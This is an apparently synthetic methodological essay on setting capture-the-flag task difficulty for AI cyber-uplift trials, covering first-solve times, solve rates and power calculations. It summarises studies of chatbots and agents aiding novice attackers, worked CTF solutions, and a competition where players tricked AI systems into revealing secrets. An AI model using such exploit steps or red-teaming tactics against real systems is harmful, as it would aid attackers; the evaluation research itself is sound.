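# Using Competition Solve Statistics to Set the Difficulty of Capture-the-Flag Tasks in AI Uplift Experiments

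## Capture-the-flag challenges and what it means to measure their difficulty

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a computer-security puzzle whose solution is a secret string of text, the flag. The author hides the flag in a deliberately flawed program, website or file, and a player can read it by finding and exploiting the flaw. Universities, companies, security conferences and hobby groups run competitions made up of these challenges, and teachers use the challenges to train and test students.

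Researchers also use CTF challenges to test whether an AI system makes people better at hacking. They give the system to some people, withhold it from others, and set everyone the same tasks. CTF challenges suit this purpose because a flag is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge the answer. But a task that almost everybody or almost nobody solves reveals little about the AI, so researchers need to know beforehand how hard each task will be for the participants. Public competitions publish figures that can indicate difficulty, such as how soon the first team solved a challenge and how many teams solved it. However, these figures come from competing teams, and the participants in an experiment are often individuals working in a timed session.

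### Challenges, competitions and training platforms

CTF events come in two main formats. In an attack-defence event, teams guard their own servers while breaking into their rivals' servers. In a "jeopardy" event, the organisers publish a list of separate challenges and teams attempt them in any order. In *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) found that more than 87 per cent of 879 events held between 2015 and 2020 used the jeopardy format. This format matters to experimenters because they can take a single challenge out of its event and give it to one person.

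Organisers sort challenges into categories. In web challenges, the player attacks a website, for instance by typing database commands into a form meant for other input. In cryptography challenges, the player tries to break an encrypted message or a faulty encryption scheme. In reverse engineering, the player works out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", the player sends a program input that makes it misbehave, such as more data than it has set aside memory for. The program usually runs on a remote server. In forensics challenges, the player starts with unfamiliar data, such as a damaged file or a recording of network traffic. Organisers put the rest under "miscellaneous".

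Many challenges pair a download with a live server. One example is MOTP, a challenge from the HKCert competition that is included in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 competition challenges for testing AI systems. The player gets a copy of a website's source code with a dummy flag in it, while the server runs the same code with the real flag. The code contains the username and password (both are "admin"). It also checks the one-time passcode with a loose comparison, which accepts a true-or-false value in place of the passcode. A player who spots both flaws can log in and collect the flag.

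During a competition, teams submit flags to a website that checks them automatically, awards points and ranks the teams on a scoreboard. Some events fix the points in advance, while others lower a challenge's value as more teams solve it. Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out that organisers who do this are already using the number of solves as a proxy for difficulty. The first solve of a challenge, called "first blood", may earn a bonus.

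Most events last a day or a few days. Among the 22 events that Janse van Rensburg and Baker studied closely, those that allowed a range of team sizes never permitted more than ten members and usually permitted fewer than five, but several large community events set no limit. *TKCTF*, the closing exercise of a university course, runs for 24 hours with teams of three or four. Zhang and colleagues count 4,493 teams in Cyber Apocalypse 2024, a much larger event run by the company Hack The Box.

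Two habits of competitors affect how the figures can be reused. Team members often divide the challenges by category, so one specialist, several people or nobody may work on a given challenge. Players also come and go, and the competition clock keeps running while a team sleeps or works on something else. The time on the clock can therefore be much longer than the working time, which is the time a person actually spends on the challenge.

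Training platforms such as Hack The Box and pwn.college keep challenges open all year, with no shared time limit. Users try them when they like, mostly on their own. The same challenge can be used in both competitions and practice. For example, Hack The Box has reused challenges from its competitions in a practice collection called CTF Try Out.

### One challenge from download to flag

Dynastic, a cryptography challenge from Cyber Apocalypse 2024, made that move. According to a player's write-up (a public account of a solution) on CTFtime, the main website for listing CTF events, players receive a zip archive with two files. The first, source.py, is the short program that encrypted the flag. The second, output.txt, contains the encrypted flag and a reminder to wrap the decrypted text in Hack The Box's standard flag format.

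The encrypted line begins DJF_CTA_SWYH. The program produced it by moving each letter of the original text forward in the alphabet by its position, counting from zero and wrapping from Z back to A. Underscores and punctuation stay the same but still count as positions.

To recover the text, the player moves each letter back by its position, counting from 0. D moves back 0 and stays D, J moves back 1 to I, and F moves back 2 to D, which gives DID. The underscore takes position 3. C then moves back 4, wrapping past A to Y, T moves back 5 to O, and A moves back 6 to U. This gives DID_YOU, and the next word is KNOW. A player who forgets to count the underscore would move C back only 3 places, get Z, and see nonsense from there on. The full text is a remark about the Trithemius cipher, the name of this scheme. The player puts the text between the braces of HTB{...} and submits it to earn the points.

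Someone who programs every week could write the reversing loop in a few lines, but someone who has never read Python must first work out what the program does, and might not manage it in an afternoon. Even players who solved the challenge disagree about how hard it was. One write-up, *Dynastic*, from the practice collection, is labelled "Medium", while another with the same title has "Personal Rating: Easy".

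### What an uplift experiment is

An uplift experiment is a randomised controlled trial in which the treatment is access to AI. The researcher randomly assigns participants to an AI group, which may use the AI system, or a control arm, which works without it. The two groups should therefore be alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else that affects hacking, so the researcher can attribute a difference in results to the AI, within the limits of random error. The researcher fixes the outcome measures beforehand, typically whether each participant completed a task and how long it took. If 30 per cent of the control arm and 45 per cent of the AI group solve a task, the uplift on that task is 15 percentage points.

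The word "uplift" also has looser uses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that some organisations mean any gain in human performance from AI, others mean specifically the help that AI gives to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has applied the word to differences between versions of a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined". For choosing tasks, the relevant meaning is the difference in performance between comparable people with and without AI. Even the group "without AI" may have some access to it, because control participants usually keep ordinary internet access and, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns, search engines now contain AI features.

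*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a cybersecurity trial that used this design, run at the research institute RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers gave 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, a series of attacks to carry out, and gave half the participants AI tools. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster. Most of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so the results on those attacks provided little information about uplift (a floor effect).

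### Three meanings of difficulty

The RAND researchers counted completions, timed the people who finished, and compared participants of different skill. Each measurement corresponds to a different meaning of "hard".

Difficulty can mean the chance that a given person solves the task within a time limit. Averaged over a group, this chance is the expected share of the group that succeeds. It always depends on a time limit, even when people quote it without one.

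"Hard" can also refer to working time, which is how long the task takes the people who solve it. This figure excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, so the median could be ten minutes whether nine in ten people solved the task or only one in ten did.

Difficulty can also mean the skill that a task requires, which is how much a person must already know or be able to do before success becomes likely. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results, expresses this as a number. The required skill includes more than insight into the puzzle. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) lists complicated toolsets and opaque workflows among the barriers that novices face, and a participant who cannot get the right tool to run may never reach the puzzle.

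Two invented challenges show how a task can be hard in one of these senses and easy in another. Turnstile is a login page with an obscure quirk in the way it compares passwords. Anyone who knows the quirk gets in within minutes, but nobody else gets in at all, however long they try. Ledger is an archive of several hundred files in an odd but fully documented format. Anyone who can write a simple script can extract the flag by following the documentation, which takes most of an afternoon. Suppose 100 people attempt both challenges, each working alone.

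| | Turnstile | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within two hours | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Solved within four hours | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Median working time of those who solved it within four hours | 10 minutes | 170 minutes |
| Skill required | Knowledge of one obscure quirk | Basic scripting |

Under a four-hour limit, Turnstile is harder when measured by the chance of success, since 80 people fail to solve it and 40 fail to solve Ledger. Ledger is harder when measured by working time, because it takes 17 times as long. Turnstile also requires more skill, at least if rare knowledge counts as more skill than common knowledge. With a two-hour limit, Ledger would have the lower chance of success, even though neither challenge would have changed.

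The example also shows why it matters which meaning of difficulty a researcher uses. An AI system that supplied the missing fact might help most of those 80 people solve Turnstile, so completions would rise sharply. On Ledger, the same system might mainly save typing. With a four-hour limit, that saving would lead to some extra completions and some shorter times, but with a ten-hour limit, nearly all of it would appear as shorter times.

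### A task, a population and a set of conditions

If 100 specialists in web security attempted Turnstile, perhaps 90 would solve it. The figure of 20 in 100 depended on who those 100 people were and on their working alone for a certain amount of time, as well as on the login page itself. Difficulty in any of the three meanings depends on the task, the population attempting it and the conditions, so a difficulty figure means little until all of these are known.

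A competition solve statistic describes how hard a task was for the teams that entered, under the rules of that event. The experimenter needs to know how hard the task will be for recruits in a laboratory, usually the control arm, under the rules of the study. The researcher therefore has to account for differences in both the people and the conditions when using the statistic to estimate the task's difficulty in the study.

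Competitions vary widely in the people they attract. CTFtime gives each event a weight from 0 to 100 that is meant to reflect its difficulty, often based on a vote of the competing teams. Janse van Rensburg and Baker found that most events clustered around 25, while DEF CON CTF, the best-known competition, scored above 90. Fifty solves at an elite event therefore suggest a much harder challenge than fifty solves at a beginners' event.

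Competitions and experiments differ in less obvious ways. Competitors choose which challenges to attempt, while participants in an experiment mostly attempt the ones the researcher assigns. Competitors also play for prizes and standing, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* cautions that incentives may dramatically affect how participants perform. Nobody could look up the answer to Dynastic on the day of its release, but several public pages now explain it, so a participant with a web browser may face a much easier task than the competitors did.

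The available tools can matter more than any of this. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which run commands themselves instead of only advising a person, on the challenges from the RAND trial. Nearly all the human participants had failed the harder challenges, despite having up to eight hours and, in half the cases, a 2025 chatbot. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance. The researchers ran the agents themselves, so the result is not a solve rate for novices equipped with agents. Still, the challenges were the same, which shows that their difficulty depends on who is attempting them and with what tools.

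Tasks that are harder for competing teams are probably often harder for one person in a laboratory too, even if their difficulty levels differ between the two settings. For example, a challenge that 4,000 teams failed to solve is unlikely to suit a novice. But Turnstile and Ledger changed places when only the time limit changed, so the order of the tasks needs checking as well as their levels.

Researchers can use three kinds of public record to measure a challenge's difficulty. First-solve time is the time from a challenge's release to the first correct flag from any team. The solve count is the number of teams or users that submitted the correct flag. Dividing it by the size of a stated group, such as all registered teams or all teams that solved at least one challenge, gives a solve rate. A difficulty rating is a label such as easy, medium or hard, which the challenge's author, a platform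 or its users assign.

These records can conflict. CryptoHack, a cryptography training site that wrote challenges for Cyber Apocalypse 2021, lists three labelled "easy" that drew 1,928, 1,217 and 919 solves. The records for Turnstile and Ledger would probably conflict more sharply. In a weekend event with several hundred teams, somebody would know the quirk and solve Turnstile within minutes, while the first solve of Ledger might take an hour or more. A researcher who relied on first-solve time would rate Turnstile as the easier task, even though 80 of 100 participants would fail it.

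## How hard the tasks of an uplift experiment need to be

A poorly chosen task raises the cost of an experiment because, when each task is scored as solved or unsolved, the control arm's solve rate largely determines how many people the researcher must recruit to detect the AI's effect. The researcher has to choose the tasks and decide how many people to recruit before the trial starts. Changing tasks halfway through would give early and late participants different tests, and choosing tasks after seeing the results would favour those on which the AI group did well by luck.

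### The same help on easy and hard tasks

Suppose an AI system triples the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a solve rate of 30 per cent means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Tripling them gives odds of 1.29, or a solve rate of about 56 per cent. In general, if p₀ is the solve rate in the control group, the rate in the AI group is p₁ = 3p₀ / (1 + 2p₀).

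If AI triples the odds of solving a task, a solve rate of 30 per cent in the control arm rises to about 56 per cent with AI, a gain of 26 percentage points. The same tripling raises a 2 per cent solve rate to about 6 per cent, a gain of 4 points, and a 90 per cent rate to about 96 per cent, a gain of 6 points. The AI gives the same help in each case, measured in odds, but chance variation in a trial of ordinary size can hide the two smaller gains.

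A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each arm:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²
```

The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which would give a false positive in one trial in 20 if the AI had no effect. The value 0.84 is for 80 per cent power, so four trials in five would detect the effect if it were real. The term in square brackets is the chance variation in the two arms, and the denominator is the squared difference between their solve rates. For a control solve rate of 30 per cent, the brackets come to 0.210 + 0.246 = 0.456 and the squared difference is 0.0689. The required sample is 7.85 × 0.456 / 0.0689, or 52 people in each arm after rounding up.

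The table repeats the calculation for other control solve rates. Its last column shows the power of a trial with 55 people in each arm, which is a realistic size. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and the median study they discussed had 110 participants.

| Solve rate, control arm | Solve rate, AI group | People needed in each arm | Power with 55 in each arm |
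|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | 409 | 18% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 174 | 35% |
| 10% | 25.0% | 97 | 56% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 61 | 76% |
| 30% | 56.3% | 52 | 82% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 55 | 80% |
| 70% | 87.5% | 82 | 63% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 237 | 27% |

The power of 18 per cent in the first row is an overestimate, because the formula is unreliable when almost nobody succeeds. With 55 people in each arm, the researcher would expect one solve without AI and three with it. Under Fisher's exact test, a common choice for such small counts, the AI group would need six solves for a significant result even if the other group had none. The power under this test is about 4 per cent.

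*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance threshold for novel causal claims at 0.5 per cent rather than 5 per cent. Using this threshold means replacing 1.96 with 2.81 in the formula, which raises every required sample size by about 70 per cent. Tasks with control solve rates of 2, 30 and 90 per cent would then need roughly 690, 90 and 400 people in each arm.

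The experiment needs the fewest people, 51, when the control solve rate is about 37 per cent. The best control rate is below one half because the AI raises the solve rate, in this case from 37 to 63 per cent. For the same reason, a control solve rate of 90 per cent is much worse than one of 10 per cent. The AI moves the harder task out of the range where nearly everybody fails, but moves the easier task further into the range where nearly everybody succeeds.

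Researchers call the loss of information at the top of the scale a ceiling effect, the counterpart of the floor effect on the harder RAND attacks. Ceiling effects also occur on tasks with graded marks. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, 68 per cent of the scores on one task were at the maximum. Human and AI graders ranked the documents from that task less consistently than those from the other task, and the researchers found the comparison of its scores difficult to interpret.

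### When a very hard task is the right one

These figures all assume that the AI multiplies the odds of solving a task by the same factor at every level of difficulty. This is more plausible than assuming a constant gain in percentage points, since a solve rate of 90 per cent cannot rise by 26 points. But an AI system that can solve a whole task itself may help far more on some hard tasks than on easier ones. If it raised a solve rate from 2 to 50 per cent, about 15 people in each arm would be enough to detect the change.

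A researcher who wants to know whether AI lets novices do something they could not do at all without it has reason to choose a task that almost nobody in the control arm can solve. But with such a task, the trial will detect the AI's effect only if it is very large, and will probably miss a tripling of the odds of success.

Researchers also have reason to set harder tasks because they want them to be realistic. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried that nobody would care about uplift in an unrealistic laboratory. A puzzle that a third of novices can solve in an afternoon may not resemble the attacks that concern a government. But participants can fail a realistic attack even when they could manage most of its steps. If an attack has five steps and 60 per cent of the people who reach each step get past it, only about 8 per cent will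 finish.

### The RAND trial

The RAND researchers ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026 to study attackers below expert level. The technical participants included people with some background in cybersecurity. The tasks covered network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. These tasks formed three attack chains, sequences of steps that make up a complete attack. Participants had up to eight hours.

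The chatbots in the trial ran on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusals made the chatbots less helpful. Aguirre and colleagues report that half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and that 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

Because of the floor effect on the two harder chains, most of the trial's evidence about completion came from the easiest chain, where the estimated uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. RAND's summary reports these differences but not the underlying completion rates, and it does not describe how the team set or piloted the difficulty of the chains.

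The formula shows that the two estimates are weak evidence. Detecting an uplift of 18 percentage points takes 71 people in each arm if the starting rate is 10 per cent, and 112 if it is 30 per cent. The trial had 157 participants, with 78 or 79 in each arm, counting novices and technical participants together. Detecting an uplift of 5 points from a starting rate of 30 per cent would take nearly 1,400 people in each arm.

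The comparison between the two skill groups is weaker still. If the participants had split evenly by skill, each of the four groups formed by skill and AI access would have had about 39 people. With completion rates near 30 per cent, the standard error of the 13-point gap between the uplifts would then have been about 15 points. The gap is in the direction expected if AI helps the least skilled most, but Aguirre and colleagues rightly call the evidence for that limited. Tasks of better-chosen difficulty would have given them three informative chains instead of one, but they would still have needed more people to compare the skill groups.

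### What a floor hides

Suppose that 55 people with AI and 55 without it attempt a task, and nobody solves it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the solve rate in each arm runs from zero to about 6.5 per cent. The researcher can conclude that this AI system, given to people like these for this long, would enable few of them to solve this task. That may be the most important finding for somebody deciding whether a model enables novices to carry out that attack.

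A result of no solves in either arm can also look like stronger evidence against uplift than it is. The confidence interval for the difference in solve rates extends about 7 percentage points on either side of zero, compared with about 17 points if 30 per cent of each arm had solved the task. The interval is narrower only because both solve rates were too low to differ by much. The AI could have raised the chance of success thirtyfold, from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent, and the trial would probably not have detected it.

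A floor effect on one task is weak evidence about easier tasks, where the same AI system might help a great deal. It also does not show whether the system would help with other attacks of similar difficulty. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule it out on routes the study left out.

The finding also becomes outdated as the tools change. The RAND participants' failures were good evidence of how much chatbots could help them in late 2025, but Sperisen and colleagues found that within months AI agents were solving the same challenges.

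### Partial credit and completion time

Researchers can recover some information from a task that is too hard or too easy by recording more than whether each participant found the flag. They can compare how many steps participants completed when few finish, and how long participants took when most finish.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues designed eight hacking tasks for novices, divided each into smaller steps, and had experts check that the steps were feasible. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, either with AI-generated code or with only the internet. The code group got 0.88 steps further on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks.

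A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46 to 72 per cent. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to having only eight tasks. Scoring by steps gives more information about each attempt, but eight tasks are still a small sample of what an attacker might do.

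Step scores can also show where along an attack chain AI makes a difference, which completion rates alone cannot. In the RAND trial, uplift among novices was largest on the first questions of the chains. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than help with every step.

Step scores also have drawbacks. A CTF challenge usually has one flag, so the researcher must add questions or extra flags for the intermediate steps, and these can reveal the route to the solution. A participant who finds a different route may earn no credit for real progress. Counting steps also gives each one equal weight, although the last may be much harder than the first. A rise of one step in the average score could therefore mean that more people can complete the attack, or only that more can begin it.

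Comparing the arms only among participants who reached a later step, such as step four, can lose the benefit of randomisation. The AI may have helped weaker participants get that far, in which case the two groups are no longer alike.

Completion times have the same problem. If seven people would need 60, 80, 100, 120, 140, 250 and 260 minutes to solve a task alone, and the limit is 240 minutes, five finish, with a median time of 100 minutes. If an AI system cuts everyone's time by 10 per cent, all seven finish, and the median rises to 108 minutes because it now includes the two slowest people.

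The remedy is to keep the people who ran out of time in the analysis and treat their times as censored, meaning known only to exceed some limit, here 240 minutes. Among all seven people, the median falls from 120 to 108 minutes, the correct 10 per cent. The RAND trial's speed-ups of 2.2 and 1.4 times also cover only people who completed a challenge, so even apart from their statistical uncertainty, they are not clean measures of how much the AI sped people up.

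With that correction, working times can show an effect of AI even when a task is too easy. Suppose that AI halves the working time, and that about two-thirds of people take between a third of the typical time and three times it. About 40 people in each arm would then be enough to detect the change, provided that nearly everyone finishes. Detecting a change in completion at a control solve rate of 90 per cent would take 237 in each arm. But the researcher would then be measuring whether AI helps people do an attack faster, not whether it makes them able to do it. *Principles and Guidelines* warns against relying on measures such as speed, which AI can improve without improving the skill that the study is meant to measure.

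### How accurate the prediction must be

A researcher who expects AI to triple the odds of solving a task should aim for a control solve rate of about 37 per cent. The larger the trial, the further the true rate can be from that target. With 55 people in each arm, power is at least 80 per cent if the true rate is between 25 and 50 per cent. With 97 in each arm, that range more than doubles in width, to between 10 and 75 per cent, and with 174 it is between 5 and 86 per cent.

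These errors are easier to work with in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a solve rate of 50 per cent is 0 logits, 25 per cent is −1.1 and 75 per cent is 1.1. Tripling the odds always adds 1.1 logits. The smallest of the three trials can tolerate an error of about 0.55 logits in either direction from the target of 37 per cent, so the predicted odds can be wrong by up to a factor of 1.7. The trial with 97 people in each arm can tolerate 1.65 logits, or a factor of 5.2.

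Rough predictions can stay within these tolerances in a moderately large trial, but a mistake about the conditions can easily exceed them. Of 100 people, 60 solved Ledger in four hours and only 5 solved it in two. A researcher who used the four-hour figure but ran two-hour sessions would overestimate the odds of a solve by a factor of 28. Even with 97 people in each arm, the chance of detecting a tripling of the odds would fall to about 55 per cent.

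Even a perfectly calibrated task needs many participants if the effect is small. If AI only doubles the odds of solving a task, an experiment needs about 130 people in each arm at the best possible difficulty, and about 205 to cover any control solve rate from 15 to 74 per cent. The researcher therefore needs to choose the smallest effect worth detecting before deciding how accurately to predict difficulty.

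A task that turns out too easy is also easier to repair than one that turns out too hard. The researcher can still analyse the solve times for an easy task if somebody recorded them, but a task that is too hard leaves nothing to analyse unless the researcher built in intermediate steps beforehand. When a prediction is uncertain, the easier of two candidate tasks is therefore the safer choice, unless the study specifically needs a task that the control arm cannot solve. For a trial with about 100 people in each arm, competition records would be useful even if they could only identify the tasks likely to fall outside the range from 10 to 75 per cent.

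## Reading first-solve times

First-solve time is the time from a challenge's release to the first team's submission of the flag. It looks like the simplest competition record to use because it gives each challenge a single number in familiar units, but it doesn't show how long other teams need. If the fastest of perhaps hundreds of teams solves a challenge in 15 minutes, nearly every team might finish it within four hours, or most might fail to.

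### How Cybench made the measure common

Cybench did much to make first-solve time a standard measure of difficulty in AI testing. Zhang and colleagues wanted to put 40 challenges from four competitions on one scale. Earlier collections of CTF challenges for testing AI had relied on points, which organisers assign before anyone has attempted the challenges. Zhang and colleagues considered points subjective and preferred a measure based on competitors' performance. They also argued that teams have good reason to race, since the first solve can bring extra points, prizes and prestige.

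Cybench uses first-solve times to choose its 40 challenges as well as to describe them. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a ratio of about 750, and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight language models from 2024. Each model ran as an agent that could issue commands on a Linux machine and had one attempt of up to 15 rounds at each challenge. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 challenges. At least one run succeeded on 73 per cent of the challenges with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes, and no model solved a challenge with a longer first-solve time.

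The boundary was less sharp when the researchers guided the models through each challenge with a series of questions. GPT-4o then solved a challenge with a first-solve time of 52 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an interactive terminal and three attempts, solved one with a first-solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes. The competing teams had no such questions, so their times are a poorer measure of difficulty for these runs. The public Cybench leaderboard nevertheless lists the longest first-solve time among the challenges each model has solved.

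In 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 challenges, ten times each, and the model solved every challenge every time. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the leading models. The boundary at 11 minutes is still good evidence that first-solve time ordered the challenges by difficulty for the agents of 2024. Whether it also orders them by difficulty for a novice working alone depends partly on how first-solve times arise.

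### The fastest of many teams

A first-solve time is the shortest of all the teams' solve times, so it depends on how many teams there are and how much their times vary. In a simple model for estimating the size of these effects, all teams start when the organisers release the challenge and work independently. Their solve times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution. The median is 3 hours and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, so about two-thirds of teams take between 1.1 and 8.2 hours.

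Write F(t) for the chance that a given team has solved the challenge by time t. The first solve comes later than t only if all n teams are still working at t, which has probability

```
P(first solve later than t) = (1 − F(t))ⁿ
```

The median first-solve time is the t at which this probability is one half, so F(t) = 1 − 0.5^(1/n). With 100 teams, F(t) is 0.0069, so the first solve typically comes when only 0.69 per cent of such teams would have finished. This is 2.46 standard deviations below the mean on the logarithmic scale, so the median first-solve time is 180 × e^(−2.46), or about 15 minutes.

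| Teams | Median first-solve time | Typical team's time divided by first-solve time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 minutes | 4.5 |
| 100 | 15 minutes | 12 |
| 1,000 | 7 minutes | 24 |
| 4,493 | 5 minutes | 37 |

The typical team needs 3 hours in every row. The last row uses the number of teams in Cyber Apocalypse 2024, the largest event Cybench drew tasks from. The smallest had just over 500 teams, and the modeled median first solve there is 9 minutes. The number of teams therefore makes only a modest difference among large events, so a rough count is good enough.

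How much the teams' solve times vary matters far more. Suppose the first of 100 teams solves a challenge after 15 minutes. If the standard deviation of the log solve times is 0.5, this suggests a typical time of 51 minutes, and almost 100 per cent of such teams would solve the challenge in a four-hour session. If it is 1, the first solve suggests a typical time of 3 hours, and 62 per cent would solve it. If it is 1.5, the first solve suggests a typical time of 10 hours, and 27 per cent would solve it. A first-solve time alone therefore does not show whether the solve rate would fall between 10 and 75 per cent, the range that suits a trial with about 100 people in each arm, even for the teams that competed, let alone for a laboratory's recruits.

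The model also assumes that every team would eventually solve the challenge, but some challenges, like Turnstile, depend on a fact that most people do not know. If only one team in five could ever solve the challenge, a field of 1,000 would contain 200 capable teams, and the median first-solve time would rise only from 7 minutes to 12. But the share of teams that solved it over a weekend would fall from nearly all to about 20 per cent, which would matter a great deal to an experimenter.

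A first-solve time also depends on luck, because it comes from a single team. If 100 teams with the assumed distribution attempted the same challenge afresh many times, the first solve would come between 8 and 24 minutes in 80 per cent of the repetitions. A challenge first solved at 10 minutes may therefore be no easier than one first solved at 20.

### Unequal teams and late starts

The model's most damaging assumption is that all teams are equally skilled, since large public events attract both professionals and beginners. Suppose 20 expert teams have a median solve time of 30 minutes and 980 weaker teams have a median of 10 hours, each group with a log standard deviation of 1. The median first-solve time is about 5 minutes, and it would hardly change without the weaker teams.

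The typical team in this field needs about 10 hours, and fewer than one in five of the weaker teams would finish within four. A researcher who treated the field as 1,000 equal teams would multiply 5 minutes by 24 and conclude that the typical team needs only about 2 hours. If the experiment's participants resemble the weaker teams, the first-solve time depends almost entirely on teams stronger than they are.

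Teams also don't all start a challenge when it is released. If only 50 of 1,000 teams open it at release, the median first-solve time under the original assumptions rises from 7 minutes to 20. Strong teams may leave a challenge until later because it is worth few points or because their specialist in that category is busy or asleep. Challenges in an unpopular category can therefore have long first-solve times without being especially hard.

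The teams are not fully independent either. Players learn from the same tutorials and use the same tools, so many of them may find or miss the same flaw. In the extreme case where teams fell into groups of ten that always finished at the same moment, 1,000 teams would amount to 100 independent attempts, and the median first-solve time would rise from 7 minutes to 15.

Even a team that sees the answer at once must open the challenge, download any files and submit the flag. First-solve times of 2 and 4 minutes may therefore differ mainly because of how long these steps took, rather than because of difficulty. A challenge that nobody solved has no first-solve time. Leaving such challenges out would make an event look easier than it was, so the researcher should record a censored time, meaning that a solve would have taken longer than the challenge was open.

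These failures do not all bias first-solve times in the same direction, so no single multiplier can convert a first-solve time into a typical solve time. First-solve times are more useful for ruling out tasks that are too hard. If hundreds of teams, some of them expert, had access to a working challenge from the start and the first solve still took many hours, the challenge is probably too hard for a novice to solve in an afternoon. A short first-solve time, however, does not show that a novice will succeed.

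### What the clock counts

The competition clock keeps running while a team works on other challenges. If a team spends 90 minutes on other challenges and then becomes the first to solve a given challenge after 20 minutes of work on it, the recorded time is 110 minutes. The first 90 minutes reflect the order in which the team attempted the challenges, not the difficulty of the one it solved.

Waiting and rest matter more as first-solve times get longer. The first team to solve an easy challenge probably opened it almost immediately, so the recorded time may be close to the time it spent working. The longest first-solve time in Cybench, 24 hours and 54 minutes, almost certainly includes sleep and work on other challenges. But several team members may also have worked on the challenge at once, so the total person-hours could even exceed the recorded time.

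Organisers can start a second clock when a team first opens a challenge. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, compared the two clocks using platform logs from a ten-day competition that HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Players tried to trick AI systems into revealing secrets or producing wrong outputs. Of 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. For each of these active teams, the researchers measured the time to its first solve of any challenge, both from the competition's opening and from the team's first launch of a challenge instance, its own running copy of a challenge.

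| | From the competition's start | From the team's first launch |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to a team's first solve | 13.6 hours | 0.32 hours (19 minutes) |
| Middle half of teams | 2.1 to 36.7 hours | 0.16 to 1.2 hours |
| Teams that took under 1 hour | 40 of 217 | 158 of 217 |
| Teams that took over 24 hours | 68 of 217 | 11 of 217 |

The medians differ by a factor of more than 40. Bozdemir and colleagues attribute the gap to when people took part rather than how long the problems took. The size of the gap is specific to this event, since people have more reason to start late in a ten-day competition than in a 24-hour one. The times are also for each team's first solve of any challenge, not its first solve of a particular challenge. That first solve was presumably often an easy one, as 213 teams solved the introductory challenge.

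The second clock can overstate or understate working time. It keeps running if a player launches an instance, goes to bed and returns the next day, which may explain some of the 11 teams that took over 24 hours. It starts too late if a player studies downloaded files for an hour before launching the server. A researcher would need an activity log or the player's own account to estimate working time closely.

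Absence distorts teams' average or median solve time more than it distorts the first solve time of an easy challenge, because the first team to solve it was usually there at the start. The distortion can be extreme on training platforms, which have no shared start and no deadline. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 70 challenges from Crucible, a platform for practising attacks on AI systems, and gave average human solve times for some of them.

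| Challenge | Users who solved it | Average human time |
|---|---|---|
| pieceofcake | 9 of 10 | 0.5 hours |
| canadianeh | 10 of 26 | 5.9 hours |
| bear4 | 148 of 180 | 41.6 hours |
| turtle | 4 of 69 | 1,296.5 hours |
| brig2 | 2 of 39 | 2,099.3 hours |
| brig1 | 5 of 90 | 2,439.9 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 2,439.9 hours would be 61 weeks of work on one puzzle. The figure makes much more sense as calendar time, about 102 days, during which the users mostly did other things. A few people who come back late can also raise an average substantially. If 140 of the 148 people who solved bear4 had finished in an hour and the other eight had returned after 30 days, the average would have been about 40 hours.

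The ranking of challenges by difficulty is also less reliable. Judged by average time, bear4 is seven times as hard as canadianeh, yet 82 per cent of its users solved it, compared with 38 per cent for canadianeh. Different people attempted the two challenges, so the solve rates do not prove that bear4 is easier, but they give reason to doubt that its time measures reflect its difficulty.

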